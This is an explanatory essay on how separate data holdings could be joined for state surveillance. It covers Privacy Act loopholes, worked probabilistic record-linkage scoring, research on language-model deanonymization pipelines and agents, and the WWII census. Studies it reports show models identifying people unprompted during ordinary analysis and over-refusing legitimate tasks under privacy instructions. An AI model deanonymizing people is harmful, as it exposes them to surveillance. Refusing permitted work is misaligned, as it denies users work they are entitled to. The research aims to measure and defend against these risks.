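# How quickly separate data holdings could be joined into state surveillance

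## What keeps records apart, and how to time their joining

Governments and companies hold detailed records on nearly everyone who earns a wage, carries a phone, drives a car or draws a benefit, but they keep them in separate places, for separate purposes and under separate rules. A tax office has incomes, a clinic has diagnoses and a phone company has call logs, and ordinarily no single official can see them all. A government that wants to watch particular people, or act against them, gains a great deal if it can combine these records.

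A data holding is a set of records that one agency or company keeps for its own purpose. Consolidation means making separate holdings usable together to get information about named individuals.

Data holdings fall into four kinds. Official records come from taxing, licensing and paying people. The US Social Security Administration, for example, keeps an earnings history for each of the more than 350 million Social Security numbers it has assigned, according to Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025), a think-tank commentary. Commercial data comes from apps, shops and lenders, and much of it passes through data brokers, companies that collect and sell information on people they don't deal with directly. Location data is one example, and the tax service, the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security and Defense all buy it. Communications data shows who contacted whom, when and from where,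 as in a phone company's call log. Camera and biometric data covers faces, fingerprints and the like. The FBI's facial-recognition system draws on more than 640 million photographs.

Many of those photographs began as driver's licence and passport pictures, so the kinds overlap. A licensing office takes a picture so that a police officer can check the driver against the card. The FBI can use the same picture to identify a stranger without anyone collecting new data.

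### One database, or one search

A government can consolidate records by copying them from many holdings into a central database. It can also leave them where they are and build a federated search, which sends one query to every connected holding. An official enters a name or an identity number, sees the results on one screen, and learns just as much as from a central database. A minister can truthfully tell parliament that no single database exists, even though officials can see a person's tax, travel and medical records side by side.

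A government can also use a federated search to find patterns across many people's records, not just to look people up one at a time. Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, aimed to search many databases, some of them private, for patterns of transactions that might precede an attack.

A federated search is easier to undo than a central store. Each holder can still log the queries, narrow them or cut the connection, whereas copies in a central store remain after the connection is cut. A central store also gives thieves more to steal at once. The breach that the US government's personnel office disclosed in 2015 affected more than 22 million people, and the office is a single agency. But a holder's power to refuse queries helps only if the holder is willing to use it, and if users can save their results, enough saved results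 amount to a central database.

### Four barriers

The most visible barrier is law. A legal firewall is a rule that forbids or limits passing records from one holder to another or using them for a new purpose. American tax law has a strict one that bars federal and state employees from disclosing tax returns, with narrow exceptions. Violations can bring civil and criminal penalties. In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Venzke (2025) counts dozens of federal laws that protect records in particular sectors, such as schools and health care.

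Separate institutions are a barrier to joining records even where no law forbids it. Each agency has its own head and lawyers, and its work depends on people telling it the truth. Guariglia and Trujillo (2025) write in *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that government kept much of its data apart to prevent one branch from using it to punish or harass people, and to keep the public's trust in civic institutions. If patients fear that a clinic's records will reach the police, fewer will come, so the clinic has its own reason to refuse to share them. That reason counts for less when one leader commands both the agency that wants the records and the agency that holds them.

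Differences in formats and identifiers also keep records apart. Record linkage means deciding whether the John Henry Doe in a tax file is the same person as the John H. Doe in a pension file and the John Doe on a state's medical rolls. It can fail for mundane reasons. Venzke's examples include California's unemployment system, which froze or delayed payments to millions of people, often because of typing errors, nicknames, inconsistent hyphens or names too long for the database. In 2024 a tool for pulling tax data into student-aid forms gave wrong income information for about 15 percent of that year's applications. State food-aid directors told government auditors in 2017 that the data for spotting people who claimed in two states was often too old or too limited to match well. A replacement system is not due until autumn 2027.

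Those examples show that careful linkage can take years, but also that agencies went ahead with careless linkage and let the people in the files suffer from the mistakes. Bad formats slow down a government that wants to avoid false matches, which link records of two different people, but a government that doesn't mind them can move much faster.

The last barrier is the labor analysis requires. When records were on paper, a clerk had to spend time compiling each dossier, and there were few clerks. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), dates the change to the 1960s and 1970s, when computers began to cross-reference files quickly. By then federal data banks held more than 1.25 billion records on American residents. This barrier has probably weakened more than any other, even though no legislature voted to remove it.

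### Purpose limitation and the Privacy Act of 1974

Most legal firewalls rest on purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an unrelated one. Its American form goes back to a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, led by the computer scientist Willis Ware. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) traces almost every later privacy law, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, to that committee's code of fair practices. The principle allows sharing when the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Its effect therefore depends heavily on who judges compatibility and on how broadly an agency words its original purpose, since "preventing fraud" can cover nearly any record of a payment.

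Congress wrote the principle into the Privacy Act after the scandals of Watergate and COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert programme against people it considered subversive. President Nixon had used tax and personnel records against his opponents. Senator Sam Ervin, the bill's main sponsor, concluded from Watergate that the law had to limit how much the government could know about any citizen. Congress rushed the Act through in the last week of its session, and it took effect in September 1975.

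The core provision of the Act, in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, bars federal agencies from disclosing a record from a "system of records" to any person or any other agency without the written consent of the individual concerned, unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. Two definitions narrow this ban. A system of records is a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name or personal identifier, so the ban doesn't cover files that nobody looks up that way. An "individual" is a citizen or a lawful permanent resident, so the ban doesn't protect people on temporary visas or undocumented immigrants.

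One of the narrower exceptions lets police and other enforcement bodies have records if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies the portion wanted. The "routine use" exception is wider. APDU (2026), an association of people who work with public data, explains that a routine use is a disclosure outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the agency's daily tasks. "Agency" here means a whole cabinet department, so a file that moves from the FBI to another office of the Justice Department has not left the agency, and the recipient only has to need it for the job.

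The Act does not define "compatible", and agencies largely decide for themselves what it means. Stuessy (2023), in *The Privacy Act of 1974*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, repeats the Justice Department's warning that the routine use exception is among the Act's most controversial provisions. APDU points out that an agency's published routine uses limit what it may lawfully do, but the agency can change those limits by publishing new wording.

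An agency that sets up a system of records, or changes one significantly, must notify Congress and the White House budget office. It must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, stating whom the system covers, what it contains and every routine use. The public has 30 days to comment on a new use, but the Act does not oblige the agency to follow the comments. Brookings describes how a government could build a central database within these rules. One agency announces a new system for preventing waste and fraud, the others each publish a routine use that lets them send records to it, and the comment period ends. Opponents could argue in court that the purposes are not compatible. If they lost, the Act would have delayed the database by a few weeks, plus the time needed to draft and review the notices.

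In 1977 the health and welfare department ran Project Match, which compared federal payrolls with welfare rolls to find government employees drawing benefits improperly. Lawyers questioned from the start whether the Privacy Act's exception for "routine use" covered such comparisons. More matches followed, and by a House committee's account the Act prevented none in its first thirteen years. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, reports the committee's finding in 1988 that it knew of no match that the Act's limits on disclosure had blocked. The Justice Department's view is still that the Act has withstood the test of time to a remarkable extent.

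In 1988 Congress set rules for computer matching that regulate the practice but forbid very little. Before two agencies compare records to check benefit claims, recover benefit debts or examine federal payrolls, they must sign an agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority and any expected savings. A board inside each agency approves the agreement, Congress receives a copy, and 30 days later it can take effect. It lasts at most 18 months and can be renewed for one more year. The most useful rule bars an agency from cutting a benefit because of a match until it has verified the information, told the person and allowed time to contest the finding. A board can waive verification for some highly reliable data, and an agency may act at once if it sees a threat to public health or safety.

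The 1988 rules have large gaps. They do not cover matches for foreign counterintelligence, most tax matches, or matches by criminal law enforcement agencies that are already investigating a named person. Ortiz adds that the rules exclude data from private companies, that nobody keeps a list of current programmes, and that regular reporting to Congress on their number ended after a 1995 law. Court cases have been rare, but in one from 2018 a judge found that the Education Department and the Social Security Administration had shared data without meeting the requirements.

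Remedies are the weakest part of the Act. A person can sue for damages only if the agency acted in an "intentional or willful" way, which courts read as somewhat worse than gross negligence. In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Chao* that even the Act's $1,000 minimum goes only to people who prove some actual damage. The Cato Institute's *Obama Administration Fights Privacy Act Liability* describes the later case of Cooper, a recreational pilot who had told the Social Security Administration that he was HIV-positive in order to claim disability payments. The agency passed this information to the Department of Transportation. The Court ruled in his case in 2012 that the Act allows no damages for mental or emotional distress. An official who knowingly makes a forbidden disclosure commits a misdemeanour and can be fined up to $5,000.

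Stopping a disclosure before it happens is harder still. The Department of Justice notes that courts have mostly held that the Act gives them no power to do so, although they have allowed such orders under a separate statute on administrative procedure. In April 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had restricted access to Social Security data by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, because the challengers had not shown that they would probably suffer irreparable harm without early relief, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The judges observed that money damages or an order to delete the data might remedy the harm later, and neither they nor the Supreme Court decided whether the access was lawful, as MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, noted. The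 possibility of a later remedy that few plaintiffs obtain therefore counted against an order that would have restricted access in time. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

### Why governments join records, and why others object

Governments have legitimate reasons to join records. They can find someone who draws a salary from one office and a welfare payment from another only by comparing the two lists, and fraud was President Trump's stated reason for his March 2025 order against "information silos". Under a 2022 agreement, the Justice Department sends the tax service the names of people who owe the government money and gets their addresses back. After the 2001 attacks, John Poindexter, the retired admiral behind Total Information Awareness, argued that analysts had to "break down stove pipes"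 between databases to see patterns they could not see in any one of them. Sharing also spares people from giving the same facts to several offices, a benefit a Senate committee cited when Congress renewed its law on government paperwork in 1995.

Objectors first point to officials who misuse their access. Venzke cites a police officer who agreed to search a state database in exchange for $5,000, and analysts who looked up former partners. Combining data is also a harm in itself, because data that identifies nobody on its own can identify someone when combined with other data. The White House budget office calls this the mosaic effect. A government that inherits a joined system may also have different aims from the one that built it.

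Much of the disagreement is about whether a narrower link would be enough. Venzke favours temporary links, each for one stated purpose, and notes that a federal commission rejected a single clearinghouse in favour of linking data project by project. That approach seems right for fraud, because two agencies can compare their lists, keep the overlaps and delete the rest. It is hard to see what a permanent database would add. Poindexter's problem is harder, because an analyst looking for an unknown pattern can't say beforehand which records will matter.

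### Six dates

Governments and machines differ widely between cases of consolidation, but we can compare the cases by recording the same six dates for each. The example in the table is invented.

| Date | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that makes the state want the records | 3 March: a bomb explodes on a train |
| Legal authority | The law, decree or agreement that permits the joining | 10 March: a decree lets the interior ministry demand travel-card records |
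| Access | The state obtains copies or a working connection | 24 March: the rail company hands the records over |
| Linkage | Records from different holdings first attach to the same named person | 5 May: analysts match card numbers to the population register |
| First use | The state first acts against an individual because of the link | 9 May: police detain a passenger |
| First effective check | A ruling, law, refusal or design stops or reverses a use of the data | 14 November: a court orders the ministry to delete the records, and it does |

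The ministry had its decree in 7 days, received the records 14 days later and took another 42 days to link them. The first detention came 67 days after the bomb, and an effective check came 189 days after that. Hypothetical protests by crowds in May and a lawsuit by a civil-liberties group in June would not have counted as effective checks, because the ministry carried on as before. If it had also ignored the court, the sixth date, that of the effective check, would be blank.

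These dates give three speeds, which need to be measured separately. Legal speed is measured from the trigger to the authority, technical speed from access to linkage, and the speed of correction from first use to the first effective check. The time between authority and access gives some indication of how hard the holder resisted. Real cases are less orderly than the example. A law passed years earlier may already permit the joining, in which case legal speed hardly matters, and sometimes officials take the data first and find the authority afterwards. Improving one speed does not necessarily improve the others. Better matching software might have cut the ministry's 42 days to an afternoon, but the passenger would still have waited 189 days for the court.

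## How records of the same person are matched, by statistics and by language models

Record linkage is simple when both files carry the same reliable identity number, because a computer can look up each number from one file in the other. Often the number is missing or mistyped, or one agency never collected it. The computer then has to rely on names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell. Statisticians worked out how to match records using these details in the 1950s and 1960s. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now match people from text that has no fields to compare, such as forum posts or interview answers.

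### From two files to a list of links

The simplest method is an exact rule, such as linking two records only if the name, birth date and postcode all agree. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* notes that exact rules make few false matches, because different people rarely share a whole set of details by chance. But a single typing error or blank field can cause a missed match, in which two records of the same person are not linked. Probabilistic linkage instead adds up the evidence from each field, so strong agreement on some fields can outweigh an error in another.

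*Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) explains to medical researchers how to link records. The analyst first cleans the data by putting names into one case, removing punctuation and titles such as "Dr", writing all dates in one format, and looking for nicknames and swapped days and months.

Comparing every record in a file of 10,000 people with every record in another file of 10,000 takes 100 million comparisons, and two files of a million people take a trillion. To reduce the number, analysts use blocking, which means comparing only pairs that already agree on something, such as region. With ten regions of equal size, blocking by region cuts the 100 million comparisons to 10 million. But the computer then never compares the two records of someone who has moved between regions.

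Within each block, the computer compares the fields one by one. It can count near matches as partial agreement. "Steele" and "Steel", for example, differ by one letter in six, which gives a similarity of 0.83. The computer then gives each pair of records a score, and the analyst chooses the threshold above which a pair counts as one person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published the standard theory in 1969, also allowed for a middle band of possible links. They proved that a score of the kind described below leaves the fewest pairs in that band for any given error rates, as *(Almost) all of entity resolution* explains.

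The UK government already uses this method on criminal-justice records. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, the ministry's Splink software compares people's details across the prison, probation and court systems. It treats two records as belonging to the same person if the probability of a match is above a set threshold, and that person then gets a new linked identifier.

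### Scoring a pair by hand

The score for each field depends on two probabilities. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person. It mostly measures data quality, and it falls when clerks make typing errors or people marry or move house. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, so it measures coincidence. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the theory behind the software, gives u for a surname as about 0.005, so about one in 200 pairs of different people share a surname.

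A field adds log2(m/u) to the score if the two records agree on it, and log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative, if they differ. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to one person.

*Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) used the values below for birth dates, postcodes and National Health Service (NHS) numbers in English hospital records. The surname row combines Splink's u with the m of 0.95 from an example by Sayers and colleagues.

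| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 | −4.31 |
| Full birth date | 0.81 | 0.00013 | +12.56 | −2.42 |
| Postcode | 0.68 | 0.00001 | +16.05 | −1.64 |
| NHS number | 0.90 | 0.00001 | +16.46 | −3.32 |

Suppose a tax file and a health file each list a woman called Kowalski, born on 14 March 1981, but with different postcodes. The matching surname adds 7.57 to the score, the matching birth date adds 12.56, and the differing postcodes subtract 1.64, for a total of 18.49. This pattern is therefore nearly 370,000 times as likely if the two records belong to one woman as if they belong to two.

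That result doesn't account for how many other people the computer could have picked. If both files cover the same million people, each tax record has one true match among a million health records. The starting odds that any two records match are therefore about one to a million, or −19.93 on the same scale. Adding this to 18.49 gives −1.44, a probability of about 27 percent, so the two Kowalskis are more likely to be different women. If the postcodes had agreed, the odds would have been about 78,000 to 1 in favour of a match.

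Those odds are right only if coincidences in one field are independent of coincidences in another, which often isn't true. Twins who live with their parents share a surname, a birth date and a postcode, so their records would get the same odds of 78,000 to 1. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that multiple births were one of the main sources of false matches, and that only the NHS number or the hospital's own patient number could tell such children apart.

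A shared identity number greatly raises the probability of a match. If the two Kowalskis with different postcodes have the same NHS number, the score rises by 16.46 and the probability that they are the same person rises from 27 percent to about 99.997 percent. An American Social Security number has the same effect. In the ideal case that Splink's guide describes, everyone has exactly one number and nobody shares it, so m is 1, u is 0 and no other field matters. Two agencies that both hold reliable Social Security numbers can skip most of the steps above. Once the data is accessible, linking it may take only as long as loading the files.

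Identity numbers are sometimes missing from real records, though less often than they used to be. In the hospital data, the NHS number was missing from 43.8 percent of records for patients born in 1992 but from only 0.7 percent for those born in 2012. The health service's exact matching rules missed 8.6 percent of true matches in 1998–2003 and 0.4 percent in 2010–2015. They missed more among ethnic minorities, people in deprived areas, foreign patients and people with no fixed address. Missed matches can also do harm outside hospitals. If officials treat the lack of a matching record as evidence that someone has no job or no visa, the mistakes will fall most heavily on people whose records are already poor.

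No threshold eliminates both missed matches and false ones. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues tried thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, checked the resulting links by hand and settled on 21.5. A lower threshold found more of the true matches but let in more false ones, and a higher threshold did the reverse. The choice affects the accuracy of a hospital's readmission rate and, when police use the links, how many people officers stop by mistake.

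### Searching for a rare trait

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a government screens 50 million people for a trait that one in 5,000 has, or 10,000 people in all. The system finds 99 percent of them, or 9,900. The number of people it wrongly flags depends on its error rate among the other 49,990,000.

| Error rate among people without the trait | Wrongly flagged | Rightly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
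|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 499,900 | 9,900 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49,990 | 9,900 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,999 | 9,900 | 66% |

An official could truthfully call the system in the first row 99 percent accurate, even though 98 of every 100 people it flags are the wrong people. For half the flags to be right, the error rate would have to be about one in 5,000, the same as the share of people who have the trait.

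A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With a 1 percent error rate, it would cut the 499,900 wrong flags to 4,999 and keep 9,801 of the correct ones. A second check helps much less if it uses the same outdated file as the first. In a citizenship check, for example, both may rely on an old record that still lists a naturalised citizen as a foreigner.

### Matching people by what they write

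Combining data can identify people even from their film ratings. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that eight ratings and their dates could single out 99 percent of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68 percent of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

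Their method gave rare films more weight than popular ones, just as a rare surname counts for more than a common one. It accepted a match only if the best candidate scored well above the second best. As a proof of concept, they compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found two very strong matches. One man's full viewing history gave them an idea of his politics, which his public ratings had not revealed.

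That method needs data that is already in columns. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do without them. Their system has three main stages, which correspond closely to cleaning, blocking and scoring in ordinary linkage:

- **Extract.** A model reads a person's posts and summarises the details that could help to identify the writer, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
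- **Search.** Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and picks out the nearest candidates.
- **Verify.** A model with stronger reasoning compares the shortlist with the original profile and chooses a candidate or abstains. The researchers then rank the answers by confidence and can discard the weaker ones.

The researchers needed people whose identities they could check without exposing anyone who was really anonymous. For the first test, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and the system had to find the right account among about 89,000. For the second, they took users of the discussion site Reddit who wrote about films in both a large general forum and smaller specialist ones, and treated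 the two sets of posts as the work of two people. For the third, they split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves separated by a year, and tried to match 5,000 earlier halves to the right ones among 10,000 later halves.

The results are given as recall, the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. The older method in the table is adapted from the Netflix attack.

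| Test by Lermen and colleagues | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit histories split in time | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

In the LinkedIn test, adding verification to the embedding search raised the share of accounts found at 99 percent precision from 4.4 percent to 45 percent. The film test was hard because the system was given only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90 percent precision, the system found 3 percent of the users with one film in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more.

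Recall fell fairly slowly as the pool of candidates grew. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. The line the researchers fitted to their results for pools of 10 to 89,000 candidates drops about 9 percentage points with each tenfold increase. If that line continued, recall would be about 45 percent with a million candidates and 27 percent with 100 million. Nobody has tested pools that large, and Lermen and colleagues give wide margins of error for such extrapolations.

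A separate experiment used an AI agent for the task, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools such as web search. The agent worked from a summary of each person's posts with the direct identifiers removed. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

These people were probably easier to find than most, since they had once published the link to their real names. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall, but argue that the system should make no more wrong guesses about an average profile. Even if they are right, precision would still fall, because fewer of the people in a real search would have a match to find. They give a formula for this:

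precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)A)

Here π is the share of people who have a match among the candidates. T is the share of those people whom the system identifies correctly, and F is the share for whom it picks the wrong person. A is the share of people without a match for whom it names anybody. In the main tests π was 1, so A didn't matter. When π is tiny, A matters most, as in the search for a rare trait.

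Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their system kept a recall of about 9 percent at 90 percent precision even when only one person in 10,000 had a match. That figure is hard to rely on. For the formula to give 90 percent precision, A can be at most about one in a million, but the experiment included only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could be 6 in 10,000, which would put precision below 2 percent. The researchers warn that their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

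### The Anthropic interviews and "weak cues"

Another group of experiments used people who had not linked their own accounts. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published, with some identifying details removed, 1,250 interviews in which its software had asked professionals how they used AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for publications that fitted the descriptions. Li checked the strongest candidates by hand and accepted six as matches. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas the interviewee could be any of the authors of a joint paper. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

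Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified nine and apparently given two more wrong answers. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to let their raw transcripts be published, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4 percent) that survived repeated checks. Outside researchers can't confirm such matches because they don't have the list of interviewees. To test the method where they knew the answers, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had given their identity on Reddit. The best five of 15 model set-ups each named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of these interviews. This rate was probably higher largely because the Reddit users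 had published so much about themselves, and Wen and Li warn against applying their figures to the whole population.

Three of the models named the right person in 15 to 28 percent of the interviews without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Newer models also did better than older ones. On 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, succeeded 42 percent of the time with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, succeeded 95 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

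*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like two agencies comparing files. In its benchmark, InferLink, a model receives two invented tables of ten people each, and one table is anonymous. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, three with common traits and two with rarer ones, such as entries to a restricted area. The researchers used each of 60 pairs of tables with three different requests, for a total of 180 tests.

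When asked to find anyone who appeared in both tables, Claude 4.5 succeeded in 92 percent of tests, GPT-5 in 85 percent and o4-mini in 48 percent. When asked to find a particular named person, they succeeded in 98, 85 and 72 percent, respectively. When asked only for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still linked the two records in 77 percent of tests, o4-mini in 40 percent and GPT-5 in 13 percent. This matters for purpose limitation because an official with a lawful reason to analyse two datasets could learn the identity of someone in them without having asked for it.

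Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 subscribers. Using only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 53.3 percent for Claude 4.5 and 56.0 percent for the original method, or 60.2 percent when that method matched dates more loosely. An agent also identified 10 people from 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. The researchers had selected those 40 because the searches repeatedly concerned the same places, jobs or interests.

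### From public text to official files

Most official records already contain a name and a birth date, and many contain a shared number, so a government can link them with methods from the 1960s, without a language model. A model would help most where the records are written in prose, such as case notes, complaints and tips, or where the government wants to connect an anonymous account to a named file. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could identify dissidents, journalists and activists in this way.

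None of these experiments measured accuracy on real government files. Results from tables of ten people with one guaranteed match are weak evidence of accuracy on files of millions, where many people have similar records. The agents that searched the web also depended on what their targets had published, and would find little about a farm worker with no online profile. A government might not face that limit, because its own registers can supply a named candidate for almost everyone. Cost would be a greater limit, since running the web agent on 50 million people at $1 to $4 each would take between $50 million and $200 million. A government would probably link everyone it could by number or birth date and save the agent for people it particularly wanted to find.

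Researchers have tested several defences, and all of them leave many people identifiable. On their 143 interviews, Wen and Li measured how often the attacking models succeeded on average:

| Defence tested by Wen and Li | Average success of the models |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names and other standard identifiers | 62% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 46% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as risky | 35% |
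| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 22% |

After masking, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85 percent of the interviews. Adding false details worked better, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors, and the method makes the text less accurate. The privacy instruction changed the answers most, but in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of tools that strip identifying details from text, found that even the best tools were far from perfect. Those built on language models balanced privacy and usefulness better but needed more computation.

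Privacy instructions can also stop models from doing legitimate work. Ko and colleagues added a privacy instruction to the tests that named a particular person. GPT-5's success in linking then fell from 85 to 2 percent, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 87 to 82 percent. Claude 4.5's success in linking fell from 98 to 3 percent, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 99 to 45 percent.

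Lermen and colleagues propose that websites limit bulk downloads and that AI companies watch for attempts to identify people. They doubt that the companies can catch most attempts, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Two of Wen and Li's five best set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching. Masking and paraphrasing protect people only if someone applies them before the text gets out, and they don't help a person whose name is already in the government's file.

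## Census and population registers in the Second World War

In the Second World War, the American government and the German occupiers of the Netherlands both used population records against minorities. Each had a single data holding that already linked names and addresses to race or religion, so neither needed the matching methods described above. The Americans used the 1940 census, which the Census Bureau had promised to keep secret, and the Germans used a register that Dutch officials had built before the war to simplify the work of town halls.

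### The promise behind the 1940 census

In his proclamation for the 1910 census, President Taft said that nobody could be "harmed in any way" by answering, and later proclamations repeated his words. According to *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the Census Bureau's own history, officials still used the 1910 answers in the First World War to pursue men who avoided the draft. Congress gave the promise legal force in the 1929 census law, which allowed only sworn census employees to read individual answers and barred anyone from using them to the detriment of the people concerned. When another federal agency asked in 1930 for the names, addresses and jobs of women in Rochester, New York, the Attorney General ruled that the Bureau could not supply them.

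Most of what we know about the next decade comes from the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, who searched the archives of several departments. In *Discussion* (2006), they describe a bill that the Justice Department drafted in late 1939 to give the FBI and military intelligence access to individual census answers. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had complained that the Census Bureau kept refusing his requests, one of which concerned a Japanese American. William Lane Austin, the census director, opposed the bill. The administration dropped it early in 1940 because an election was coming and the bill might have discouraged people from answering that year's census.

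In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, was working to change the law within days of taking over. The Senate passed his bill that August, but it stalled in the House. On 11 December, four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, he proposed an executive order instead. That failed too, and the budget director refused to include the measure in the administration's war powers bill. Capt therefore arranged for a House committee to add it in February 1942.

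The Second War Powers Act became law on 27 March 1942, 110 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Section 1402 let the Secretary of Commerce give any census record to any agency whose head asked in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". President Roosevelt's regulations, issued on 9 May, required the agency to say who would use the information and how. They did not require a judge to approve the request or anyone to tell the people named in the records. Officials had been pressing for the same power for more than two years, so the 110 days understate how long Congress took to grant it.

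### Neighbourhood counts and the removal from the West Coast

The army acted before the new law. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reports that the Census Bureau issued its first special figures on people of Japanese ancestry two days after Pearl Harbor, using the census question on race. John Franklin Carter, an adviser to Roosevelt, had already asked for such figures by county "at the earliest possible moment" in a memo of 14 November 1941, quoted in *Before Pearl Harbor* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2023).

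In January 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied the military with figures for census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to San Francisco to help with the removal of Japanese Americans. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The Bureau produced the figures ahead of the normal schedule by running a duplicate set of punched cards through tabulating machines. In a 1980 memo, Vincent Barabba, a later census director, cited a government report that called the census the most important single source of information for the removal.

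Roosevelt had authorised the removal by executive order on 19 February. The army issued its first exclusion order for a particular community on 24 March, three days before Congress lifted the confidentiality of names. Over the following months it sent more than 100,000 people to camps. The Western Defense Command's *Final Report on the Evacuation of Japanese from Certain Military Areas* (1943) called the removal a military necessity. Hoover argued at the time that the security case for mass removal had not been made, and a federal commission later blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

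Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, described how the figures were used in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. He said they showed the army which blocks to go to, though they identified nobody. The army then posted orders on those streets telling residents to report, and the people who obeyed supplied their own names. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", meaning counts for areas small enough to guide an operation on the ground. The 1929 law protected individual answers but barely covered counts, so the Bureau could help the army find people without showing it any census forms. The army would probably have removed Japanese Americans even without the figures, but it would first have had to find out where they lived.

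### Seventy-nine names in seven days

The only confirmed release of Japanese Americans' names came more than a year later. On 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, whose department included the Secret Service, asked the Census Bureau for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau delivered them seven days later, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. The list had 79 names (Los Angeles Times, *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data*, 2007) and gave each person's age, sex, citizenship and occupation (El Nasser, *Confidential Census Bureau Data Was Used to Round Up Japanese-Americans*, 2007).

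The Secret Service said it was investigating threats to the president. On a train to an internment camp in March 1942, Juichi Uyemoto had reportedly told another passenger that they ought to have the "guts" to kill Roosevelt. By the time of the request, 17 months later, he was in a mental hospital. Nobody has established what the Secret Service did with the 79 names.

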